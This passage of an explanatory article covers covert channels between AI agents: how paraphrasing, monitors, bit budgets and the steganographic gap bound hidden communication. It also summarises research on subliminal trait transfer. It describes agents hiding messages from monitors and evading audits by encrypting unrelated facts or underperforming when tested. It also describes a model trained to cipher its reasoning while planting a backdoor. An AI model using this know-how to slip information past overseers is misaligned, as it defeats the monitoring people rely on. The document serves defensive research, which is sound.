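They therefore suggest paraphrasing mainly for important security applications or for a model that monitors others. Overseers can also use it for spot checks, comparing what a model does with and without paraphrasing. Such checks might catch a model that needs hidden reasoning to sabotage many tasks, but could miss one that uses it only rarely. Overseers should also keep the original text, since it may contain revealing remarks that the paraphraser drops as unnecessary.

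### A measured reduction without a proved limit

These experiments show that paraphrasing can remove most of the information from particular codes, but they do not prove a limit on how much other codes could carry. Calculating the channel's capacity would require the probability of every possible rewrite of every possible text, and there are too many of these probabilities to list for a 200-character note.

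Testing a few codes can give a lower bound on the number of bits that get through. Roger and Greenblatt treat their 3 bits per kilobyte as a cautious estimate because they assume their own codes are at least as good as any a language model would use, but they acknowledge that models with long training might find better ones. Zhou and May likewise say that they did not determine the capacity of the signals they studied.

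The limit that the company can prove for a rewritten 200-character note is therefore still the 1,200 bits from counting characters.

A stricter design could have a lower limit. Let q(y) be the probability that a trusted model would write the note y knowing only what the receiver already knows. Suppose the paraphraser never produces a note with more than 2ᵇ times that probability, whatever the agent's text x was:

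p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵇ q(y)

The largest entries in the columns of the channel's table then add up to at most 2ᵇ, because the probabilities q(y) add up to 1. The min-capacity is therefore at most b bits, and so is the ordinary capacity. Language models calculate the probabilities of the texts they write, so a filter could check this condition for each note and send a standard notice whenever a note fails. The notice is one more thing the receiver can observe, which raises the limit slightly to log₂(2ᵇ + 1) bits.

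This limit covers wording and meaning together. If the trusted model would give each of the eight reasons for an order equally often, b = 3 is enough to pass on the agent's reason every time. But if the agent reports something that the trusted model would write only once in a million times, b must be about 20. An ordinary paraphraser, which follows the original closely, would often fail such a check.

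## Measuring the capacity that remains

Overseers can calculate a filter's residual capacity, the capacity left after filtering, if they know the probability of every observation for every action. Nobody knows these probabilities for a paraphraser or a computer with irregular delays, so overseers have to run tests.

### Upper and lower bounds

Counting gives an upper bound on capacity, because no code can carry more bits than the number of possible observations allows. Testing a particular code gives only a lower bound. If one sender gets 2 bits through a filter, the capacity is at least 2 bits, but a better code might carry more. A lower bound can therefore show that a filter fails, but the company needs an upper bound to show that a filter is safe.

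The upper bound on the remaining capacity can be far higher than what tested codes would carry. For a rewritten 200-character note, the bound is 1,200 bits, while the codes that Roger and Greenblatt tested would carry only about 0.6 bits.

An upper bound can also be much too high. Min-capacity is never below ordinary capacity, but Wu and colleagues note that it can be larger by any factor. If the third user of Millen's machine flips the bit 49% of the time, the min-capacity is 0.029 bits and the capacity is 0.00029 bits, about a hundred times less.

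The number of tests limits how large a leak they can reveal. *NIFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that runs a program on many inputs and counts the distinct outputs that depend on the secret. The logarithm of that count is a guaranteed lower bound on the program's capacity. But finding each output takes at least one run, so a million runs can never show a leak of more than 20 bits. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL, could leak up to 64 kibibytes (524,288 bits) per run.

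### From decoded messages to bits

Roger and Greenblatt's test needs far fewer runs because the testers choose the message. They record the share f of trials in which the receiver recovers the whole random string of n bits. To convert f into bits, Roger and Greenblatt assume that the string otherwise turns into any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong strings with equal probability:

C = n − f log₂ (1/f) − (1 − f) log₂ ((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

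The receiver's string has n bits of entropy, and the two subtracted terms together are the uncertainty that someone who knows the sender's string still has about it. The coin-toss filter for suppliers follows the same formula, with eight suppliers in place of 2ⁿ strings.

If the receiver recovers a 30-bit string 5% of the time,

C = 30 − 0.22 − 28.57 = 1.2 bits

For long strings the result is close to f × n, here 1.5 bits.

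The formula can greatly underestimate the leak because it ignores partly correct strings. Suppose each of the 30 bits independently arrives correctly 90.5% of the time. The whole string then arrives correctly in 5% of trials, so the formula again gives 1.2 bits. But the true capacity is 16.4 bits, which a sender could use by adding redundancy to correct the errors.

Treating each bit as a separate channel avoids this mistake but underestimates the capacity. If a 30-bit string arrives intact 5% of the time and is completely scrambled otherwise, each bit is right 52.5% of the time. Thirty separate channels with that accuracy carry only 0.05 bits in total, although the string carries 1.2. Roger and Greenblatt found that this method drastically underestimated some codes. They also tried a method based on how many bits of each string had flipped. It gave the highest estimates, mostly because it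 fitted chance patterns in the data, and it gave 0.1 bits for 256 random strings that carried no information. Their overall results did not depend much on the choice of method.

A short test can also miss rare successes. If the receiver never recovers a 30-bit string in 256 trials, the true success rate could still be about 1.2%, which corresponds to 0.26 bits per answer under the same formula.

### Why a dead channel seems to carry a little

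Testers can instead count how often each combination of sent and received bits occurs and calculate the mutual information from these frequencies. This method also uses the partly correct strings, but chance patterns in the sample make the result slightly too high.

Suppose a filter has destroyed a channel and the receiver guesses at random. In 500 trials it should be right 250 times on average, but by luck it might be right 261 times or only 239. Both results give an estimated capacity of 0.0014 bits, because a receiver that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right. Chance errors in either direction therefore raise the estimate above the true value of zero, and averaging the estimates from repeated tests does not remove this bias.

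If the receiver is right in a share 1/2 + δ of trials, the estimate is about 2δ²/ln 2 bits. For random guesses in N trials, the average of δ² is 1/(4N), so a dead channel appears to carry

1/(2N ln 2) bits

on average, or 0.0014 bits for N = 500. For a table with r possible inputs and c possible outputs, the excess is about

(r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

The Miller-Madow correction subtracts this excess. The correction matters more for larger tables. With 16 possible messages, 16 possible guesses and 500 trials, the excess is about 0.3 bits, and the correction becomes unreliable because there are only about two trials per cell.

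The correction removes the average error, but individual tests can still be wrong. For a channel with two inputs and two outputs that carries no information, the corrected estimate is still positive about a third of the time. Testers usually replace negative estimates with zero, which raises the average estimate to 0.0007 bits.

Testing for any leak requires knowing how large a leakage estimate chance alone can produce. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha worked out the distribution of the estimate and used it to build a statistical test for zero leakage. They applied the test to a Mixminion remailer, a server that forwards email anonymously, to see whether the timing and size of outgoing messages revealed their destination.

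*Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016), a study of leaks through computer hardware, compares the capacity measured in the original data with the capacity measured after shuffling. The shuffling assigns the recorded outputs to the inputs at random, which destroys any real connection, so that only apparent capacity remains. If the original data do not clearly exceed the shuffled data, the paper treats the test as inconclusive, not as proof that there is no channel. Looking at a plot is less reliable. One of the paper's heat maps showed no visible pattern but could have hidden a channel of 0.7 bits.

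With 500 trials of a yes-or-no signal, a channel that leaks nothing produces an uncorrected estimate above 0.0055 bits one time in 20. A real leak of 0.003 bits per action would usually produce an estimate below that threshold, yet it could carry a 128-bit key in about 43,000 actions. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) repeats each attack a million times. For a yes-or-no signal, that many trials would lower the threshold to about 0.000003 bits.

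Min-capacity is harder to estimate from recorded behaviour. Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed number of samples is enough in general, because an input that almost never occurs can change the result. For example, if an agent has three actions that the receiver can always tell apart, the min-capacity is 1.58 bits, even if the agent uses the third only once in a million orders. A record without the third action would give an estimate of 1 bit. Overseers can avoid this problem by trying every action themselves, which is possible when the agent chooses among eight suppliers but not when it can word a note in any way it likes.

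### Fifteen codes against one monitor

Metere used mutual information with the Miller-Madow correction to test Enclawed's monitor for agents' outgoing messages. The test included fifteen working codes for text, timing, images and sound, each with a receiver that knew the code. For each text code, Metere pooled the pairs of sent and received bits from all 20 trials and all positions in the secret.

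With all the monitor's rules in force, the estimate was zero for fourteen of the fifteen codes. The exception used the average brightness of images, which the monitor limits but does not block. A sender that encoded 1 bit per image this way still got its message through.

The test also separated strong defences from weak ones. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity, while releasing messages at a fixed pace eliminated it. For data hidden in tones too high for people to hear, the receiver still got 52.7% of the bits right after filtering. Calculating capacity from that accuracy alone would give 0.002 bits, but the corrected estimate was zero.

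"Zero" here means that a particular receiver learned nothing measurable from a particular code. Metere presents the set of codes as a starting point that others can extend. The test does not cover a monitor that has a language model rewrite each message, because the output varies and the test would need a live model. Metere expects such rewriting to remove more capacity than the fixed word replacements do, but the test provides no evidence for this.

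Pooling can also hide a leak. Suppose a filter passed on the first half of every secret unchanged and flipped every bit in the second half. The pooled pairs would look like random guesses, so the estimate would be zero, but a receiver that knew about the flips could read the whole secret. A separate table for each position would reveal the leak, though each table would contain fewer trials.

The monitor also uses an upper bound. When it finds an encoded block of text, it counts 6 bits per character against the budget for that destination. Metere acknowledges that this overcounts and may penalize harmless attachments, but considers overcounting the safer error.

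### The steganographic gap

All these tests require a code to test. Anwar and colleagues look instead at whether a message helps its suspected receiver more than it helps an equally able agent that lacks the code. Both agents do the same audit task, such as answering a question about a confidential fact, once with the message and once without it. The message's usable information for an agent is

best average score with the message − best average score without it

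The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the comparison agent's. Dividing it by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap, the share of the benefit that only the receiver gets.

Suppose an auditor asks whether the purchasing agent's company is about to shrink, and guessing is right half the time. Given a month of orders, the second AI system is right 80% of the time and a comparison agent 55%. The orders therefore improve the second system's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the comparison agent's by 5. The gap is 25 points, and the normalised gap is 25/30, or 83%. The comparison agent's 5-point gain reflects what anyone could infer from the orders.

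The same test can give a lower bound in bits, even though the gap itself is not a number of bits. To be right 80% of the time about an evenly split yes-or-no fact, the receiver must have learned at least 0.28 bits about it.

Usable information also does not obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a text adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it can make the text much more useful to a reader who could not decrypt it. A trained paraphraser could therefore nearly close the gap without necessarily reducing the capacity.

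The gap is most useful where nobody has innocent text to compare with, as with the reasoning of language models. Measuring the gap instead requires an audit task with known answers and a suitable comparison agent. It can reveal even a signal that perfectly matches innocent behaviour, as long as the signal improves the receiver's performance.

Anwar and colleagues also relate the gap to Cachin's divergence. Suppose the audit task is to tell messages with hidden content from innocent ones, and the receiver can always do this. If the divergence is at most ε nats, the normalised gap is at least 1 − √(ε/2). At 0.005 nats, statistical tests do little better than chance, and the normalised gap is at least 95%.

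### Experiments with known codes

Anwar and colleagues first checked whether the gap grows as a text becomes harder to read. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, with the numbers spelled out as words. Reading this reasoning raised its accuracy from 32% to 91%. A copy of the model then read versions with some or all of the words in Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The normalised gap was 41% with half the words in cipher and 100% with all of them in cipher.

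In another experiment, small models were trained to track a series of coin flips. One model used two codewords for heads and tails, another used those two plus two more, and a third used ordinary language.

| Receiver's codewords | Codewords the comparison agent knew | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | All four | about 0% |
| Four | Two | 29% |
| Four | None | 92% |
| Two | None | 70% |

The comparison agent lacked two codewords in both the second and fourth rows, but the gaps were very different. Counting missing codewords would therefore be a poor substitute for the test.

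They also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while hiding a backdoor in a computer program. The audit task was to find the secret input that activates the backdoor. After 5,000 training examples, the trained model found it from the reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5, which had no cipher training. After 6,000 examples, the trained model found it only 24% of the time and GPT-5 never did. The normalised gap, which is the difference between the two rates divided by the trained model's rate, rose from 65% to 100%, even though the reasoning had become much less useful to the trained model. Auditors therefore need to look at both the gap and the trained model's success rate.

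Information can leak even when the gap is zero. One model learned to summarize loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, and the tone revealed the decision. The original, untrained model could read the tone as well as the trained one, with about 88% accuracy for both. Anwar and colleagues therefore do not count this as steganography, but it would still be a leak for a company that wanted to keep the information private.

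### Choosing the comparison agent

The gap can be positive without any hidden message if the comparison agent is less capable. It can also be too small if that agent can decode the message. In the backdoor experiment after 5,000 examples, the gap was 56 points with GPT-5 as the comparison agent but only 9 with an untrained GPT-4.1. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a model from the receiver's family may partly decode its cipher.

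A weaker agent does not always increase the gap. On the mathematics problems, unciphered reasoning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 78 points, compared with 59 for the larger receiver. The small model gained more because it did so badly without the reasoning, so the gap was negative.

Unfamiliar style can also mislead the comparison agent. For the six codes planted in loan summaries, the receiver was always right, and the gap between its accuracy and the comparison agent's ranged from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap came from a code in the headings, where the comparison agent was right only 48% of the time. When it was asked to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points. Auditors can guard against this by trying several comparison agents and giving each of them time to work on the text.

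### Choosing the audit task

The same text can produce a large gap on one task and almost none on another. Anwar and colleagues encoded all the words of some mathematical reasoning in Rot13 but left the numbers readable. The gap was less than 1 point when the task was to find the answer, but 45 points when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being part of an evaluation.

A sender can provably evade any finite list of audit tasks by encrypting a fact unrelated to all of them. An audit that checks whether the purchasing agent's orders reveal plans to shrink would miss an encryption key hidden in the same orders. Adding tasks can reduce the number of secrets that escape the audit, but not to zero.

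The audit must also include whatever else the receiver will know. Suppose the receiver will later see a random bit W that the auditors left out. The sender encrypts a 0 if W matches the answer to the audit question and a 1 if it does not. During the audit, decrypting this bit does not help the receiver guess the answer, so the gap is zero. Once the receiver sees W, it can combine W with the decrypted bit to get the answer. The test also misses a message that the receiver uses only after the audit.

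Finally, a receiver that recognizes the audit could perform badly on purpose. Ignoring the message completely might look suspicious, so the receiver would have to do about as well as the comparison agent. Anwar and colleagues suggest making this harder by keeping the comparison agent's identity secret or by using several comparison agents at once.

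## Whether a small capacity means small harm

After overseers estimate a filter's residual capacity, they have to decide how many bits they can accept, which depends on what the receiver could do with them.

### Thresholds in bits per second

The best-known limits come from the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers (the Orange Book). According to the National Computer Security Center, the criteria first appeared in August 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985. Their chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel's rate as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, the speed of many terminals at the time. Under these guidelines, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, because removing them could be expensive and slow the system down for honest users. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel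 that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

None of these figures depends on what leaks. At 1 bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes. The purchasing agent's orders carry 16.9 bits an hour, about a twentieth of the rate at which even the recording rule applies, yet eight orders can carry a key. A newer control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, instead lets each organization set its own maximum. The organization then has to work out what a given number of bits could do.

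### Short messages over a channel with zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang object that a short message may not be safe even if the capacity is zero. In their example, a noiseless channel gets slower with every use. The first bit takes 1 tick, the second takes 2 and the third takes 4, so n bits take

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 ticks

The average rate for an n-bit message, n/(2^n − 1), falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. A 128-bit key would take more than 10³⁸ ticks, so the channel could leak a short message but not, in practice, a key of that length.

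In a second, worse example, a channel transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero. Someone who received 100 bits of a 128-bit key this way would have only 28 bits left to guess, or about 268 million possibilities, which a computer can try quickly.

Moskowitz and Kang propose a small message criterion for short messages. It defines which messages are tolerable based on their length, the time they take to send and their fidelity (how accurately they arrive). A designer might not care about a 10-bit message that takes a week to send, but might care a great deal if it takes a second. The criterion can become stricter as the data become more sensitive, and designers should use it together with capacity. They do not propose specific numbers.

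The time limit matters a lot for the filter that replaces half of the purchasing agent's supplier choices at random. The receiver reads a 3-bit message correctly 56% of the time after one order, but more than 99% of the time after the message has been repeated for a day. The filter would therefore meet a limit that caps fidelity at 60% within an hour, but fail one that caps it at 90% within a day.

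Fidelity also has to be compared with guessing. A receiver can guess an evenly split yes-or-no answer correctly half the time without any channel, but 50% fidelity for a 10-bit message would be a serious leak.

### Spending one bit on the most damaging fact

To apply the small message criterion, designers need to know how long a damaging message is. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents can choose the message themselves and make it very short. He calls this the strategic confinement problem, "strategic" meaning that the agents can reason about what to send and how the other agent will interpret it.

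In Lampson's original problem, a program might leak an arbitrary fragment of a customer's file through its bill, with no reason to prefer the most damaging part. A strategic program could instead choose one valuable fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the sender and receiver both already know which question is being answered, the channel has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit.

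The bit can also select an action. Two agents might know two plans, each of which works only if both agents follow it, and one bit is enough to tell them which to follow. Schroeder de Witt connects this to Robert Aumann's 1974 work in game theory, in which a mediator coordinates players by sending them short private recommendations.

Schroeder de Witt argues that the agents choose what to keep according to the damage it does, so the limit on leaked bits no longer implies a similar limit on harm. He accepts that this is compression, that capacity already allows for the best possible code, and that the limit on leaked bits remains correct. Earlier research also measured information leaks by their value to an attacker, but the analyst had to specify that value in advance, whereas here the agents can look for the most valuable fact themselves.

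How well agents can do this without prior agreement is less certain. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games. But he also cites preliminary work suggesting that independent agents' success depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge.

A limit on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm, he writes, if overseers can establish at least one of three conditions:

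- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The residual capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The first two conditions are hard to establish for language models, because nobody can fully specify their behaviour and different models often learn from much of the same text. The third is often easy to meet when harm is spread over many bits. For instance, a leak of 1,000 bits reveals little of a large customer database, and does little harm if no small part of the database is especially damaging.

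However, the third condition is too weak as stated for a yes-or-no fact. If the two answers are equally likely, the fact has 1 bit of entropy. A channel that flips the answer 1.3% of the time has a capacity of only 0.9 bits, but the receiver still gets the right answer 98.7% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact. He concludes that if the sender is strategic, overseers have to remove the channel and not just reduce it.

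### What a limit on min-capacity still guarantees

Min-capacity limits how much an observation can improve a single guess, even when the agent is strategic. If it is 1 bit, the observation can at most double the chance of guessing correctly. A random 128-bit key remains almost impossible to guess, because the chance rises to at most 2⁻¹²⁷ from 2⁻¹²⁸. But an evenly split yes-or-no fact can be fully revealed, because doubling a chance of one half gives certainty.

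Issa and colleagues prove that the limit applies to any fact that depends on the secret, even if the attacker chooses the fact after seeing the observation. It also holds if the attacker gets several guesses or needs only an approximate answer. The agents therefore cannot exceed the limit by picking a different target, but they can pick one for which a small factor is enough.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password and a program reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. For an attacker who wants the whole list, the leak raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an attacker who wants just one password, no matter whose, it raises the chance from about one in 1,000 to certainty. The leak multiplies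 the chance of success by 2¹⁰ in both cases, so it measures 10 bits for either attacker.

A leak can also do harm without helping the attacker guess correctly. In another example from Alvim and colleagues, one person in 125 has cancer, and a test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. The best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so measured by correct guesses, the test leaks nothing. But a positive result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to 9.4%, which could matter a lot to an insurer. The test's min-capacity is 0.87 bits, and they note that min-capacity limits the leak however the attacker values different outcomes.

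Harm usually depends on the difference between two chances and not on their ratio. Issa and colleagues derive a limit on this difference as well. If the min-capacity is ℓ bits and the chance of success after the observation is p, the chance before it was at least 2^(−ℓ)p. The increase is therefore at most

(1 − 2^(−ℓ))p ≤ 1 − 2^(−ℓ)

For 1 bit this is 50 percentage points, and for 0.01 bits it is 0.7.

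### A limit on harm for leaks far below one bit

Ordinary mutual information also limits harm if the leak is small enough. Suppose the harm depends on the secret S and on what the receiver does, and let H be the difference between the most and the least harm possible. To see what the leak adds, we can compare the real situation with an imaginary one in which the receiver's observations Y have the same frequencies but are independent of the secret. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two situations is the mutual information I(S;Y).

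Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any event can differ between them:

difference ≤ √(I(S;Y)/2), with the information in nats

This applies to the event that the harm exceeds any given level. Averaging these probabilities over all levels gives the expected harm, so

change in expected harm ≤ H √(I(S;Y)/2)

A leak of 0.01 bits is 0.0069 nats, and the square root of half that is 0.059. The leak can therefore change expected harm by at most about 6% of its range.

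In the imaginary situation, the receiver learns nothing about the secret from the channel. The receiver could create the same situation without a sender by inventing observations at random, so any harm beyond what occurs there is due to the leak. The derivation assumes nothing about the sender's code or the receiver's plan, so the limit holds for any strategy. It also holds if the agents share a key or other knowledge, as long as the filter's noise is independent of what they share and the filter's total capacity is at most 0.01 bits.

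This inequality protects the company here, but it also protects a sender with a small divergence by limiting how well overseers can detect that sender.

| Total leak (bits) | Most harm it can add, if the limit is on mutual information | Most harm it can add, if the limit is on min-capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.6% of the range | 0.007% of the range |
| 0.01 | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 18.6% | 6.7% |
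| 1 | 58.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 87.5% |

The mutual-information limit is almost exact for small leaks. A receiver who gets 0.01 bits about an evenly split yes-or-no fact can be right 55.9% of the time instead of 50%. The harm grows with the square root of the leak, so cutting the harm to a tenth requires cutting the leak to a hundredth.

This makes Schroeder de Witt's conclusion somewhat less strict. Overseers can leave some of a channel's capacity in place, but they have to reduce it far more than usual. A single choice between ordering and not ordering can carry 1 bit, which is a hundred times 0.01 bits. In the incident-routing test by Pandey and colleagues, the filter left at most 0.028 bits per message about a yes-or-no fact, which limits the added harm from one message to about 10% of the range.

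The formula also shows that making H smaller reduces the possible harm. If the worst loss the receiver could cause is $10 million, a leak of 0.01 bits could add as much as $589,000 to the expected loss. If the receiver needs a person's approval for any commitment above $10,000, and no other harm is possible, the same leak could add at most $589 per commitment, and even a complete leak could cost no more than $10,000 each time. Schroeder de Witt likewise suggests designing systems so that the harm stays limited even if the agents manage to communicate.

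### Leaks that add up

These limits apply to the total leak, not to the leak per action. If each order leaks 0.01 bits about the same yes-or-no fact, a receiver who takes a majority vote over the orders will be right about 88% of the time after 100 orders and about 98% after 300.

The hidden capacity of paraphrased text adds up in the same way. At the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt estimated for their codes, sending a 128-bit key takes about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 English words. An agent that writes reports or code all day could produce that much quickly.

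How long the secret stays valuable therefore matters as much as the rate. If the company replaces its key every day, the receiver has 24 orders to learn each one. When half the supplier choices are replaced at random and the agent has no other choices to signal with, 24 orders have a total min-capacity of 52 bits. The receiver's chance of guessing the key is then at most 2⁻⁷⁶, less than one in 10²². If the company keeps the same key for weeks, the agent can send all of it.

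Nobody can replace a medical diagnosis or a plan to close a factory in this way, so leaked information about them accumulates for as long as they matter. Withholding such a fact from the sender is a safer defence if the sender's task does not require it.

### Bit budgets that refill

A budget can directly limit the total amount of hidden information. The monitor that Metere describes keeps a separate budget of bits for each destination and refills it at a fixed rate. The more information a suspicious message might hide, the more of the budget it uses. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages to that destination.

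If the bucket holds B bits and refills at r bits an hour, the charges over T hours can add up to at most

B + rT bits

With a bucket of 64 bits and a refill of 1 bit an hour, a sender could transmit a 128-bit key in 64 hours. If the company changed the key every day, the sender could send at most 88 bits of each key. A budget that never refills would put a fixed limit on the total, but an honest agent that sometimes triggers the monitor would eventually use up the budget and have to stop.

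Refilling the budget lets honest work continue, but it also lets the total leak grow with time. The budget limits only the signals that the monitor counts. A signal in the choice of supplier, or in wording that looks normal, uses none of it. If receivers at ten destinations work together, they can combine ten budgets.

The limit on leaked bits has to suit the secret. A 64-bit limit usefully protects a key but not a yes-or-no fact, which needs only 1 bit. To keep the added harm below 6% of the range of possible harm, the company could allow no more than 0.01 bits in total, and a single message with two equally likely versions exceeds that.

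### Traits passed on through training data

A hidden channel can also change the receiver instead of informing it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le et al., *Nature*, 2026) reports that a model (the student) trained on text written by another (the teacher) picked up some of the teacher's traits, even though the text was unrelated to those traits. The paper calls this effect subliminal learning.

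In the main experiment, a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love owls, continued sequences of numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything but properly formatted numbers, and 10,000 of the remaining answers were used to train a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano. Before training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and afterwards more than 60%. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

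In a more worrying version, the teacher was GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code. This training also makes the model give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the sequences it wrote. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave hostile or dangerous answers almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. The rate was about 8% when the training data was written solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, although the filter had removed all wrong answers and anything that looked suspicious.

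The channel in these experiments is not small. One three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits, while naming one of the ten animals and trees in the main tests takes only 3.3. The filter removed visible references to the trait but left the numbers statistically dependent on it. By the data-processing inequality, the student could not have learned the trait from the filtered numbers if they had been independent of it.

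Nobody designed a code or intended to signal, which shows that the first of Schroeder de Witt's three conditions is not enough for this kind of harm. A sender can pass on the one trait that matters without being strategic. The models' common origin seems to serve as the code. Students generally learned the trait only if they started from the same model as the teacher or from a closely matched one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, could pass traits to each other.

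Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, it almost always moves partly in the same direction as the teacher did. The theorem covers only a single small step, so it does not show how strong the effect will be after full training.

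Putting the same sequences into a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not change its preferences. Two agents that only exchange messages are therefore not exposed to this effect, but it could matter if developers later train a model on an agent's messages or actions.

Other researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it on open models, mainly with LoRA, a form of training that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt (standing instructions) used in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Nief and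 colleagues call the channel fragile, but they could not examine OpenAI's training method, which Cloud and colleagues used for most of their results.

A common origin may not always be necessary either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

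Paraphrasing can add a trait as well as remove one. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase texts, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Training a student model on them raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference could transfer even when the texts contradicted it. A company that trains a model on paraphrased messages therefore also has to consider the paraphraser's traits.

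Developers can instead limit how much training changes the student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty that keeps the student's predictions close to those of the original model, especially early in training. On models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the penalty suppressed the traits better than paraphrasing did, and the student still learned most of what it was supposed to. A stronger penalty suppressed the traits further, but the student learned less of its task.
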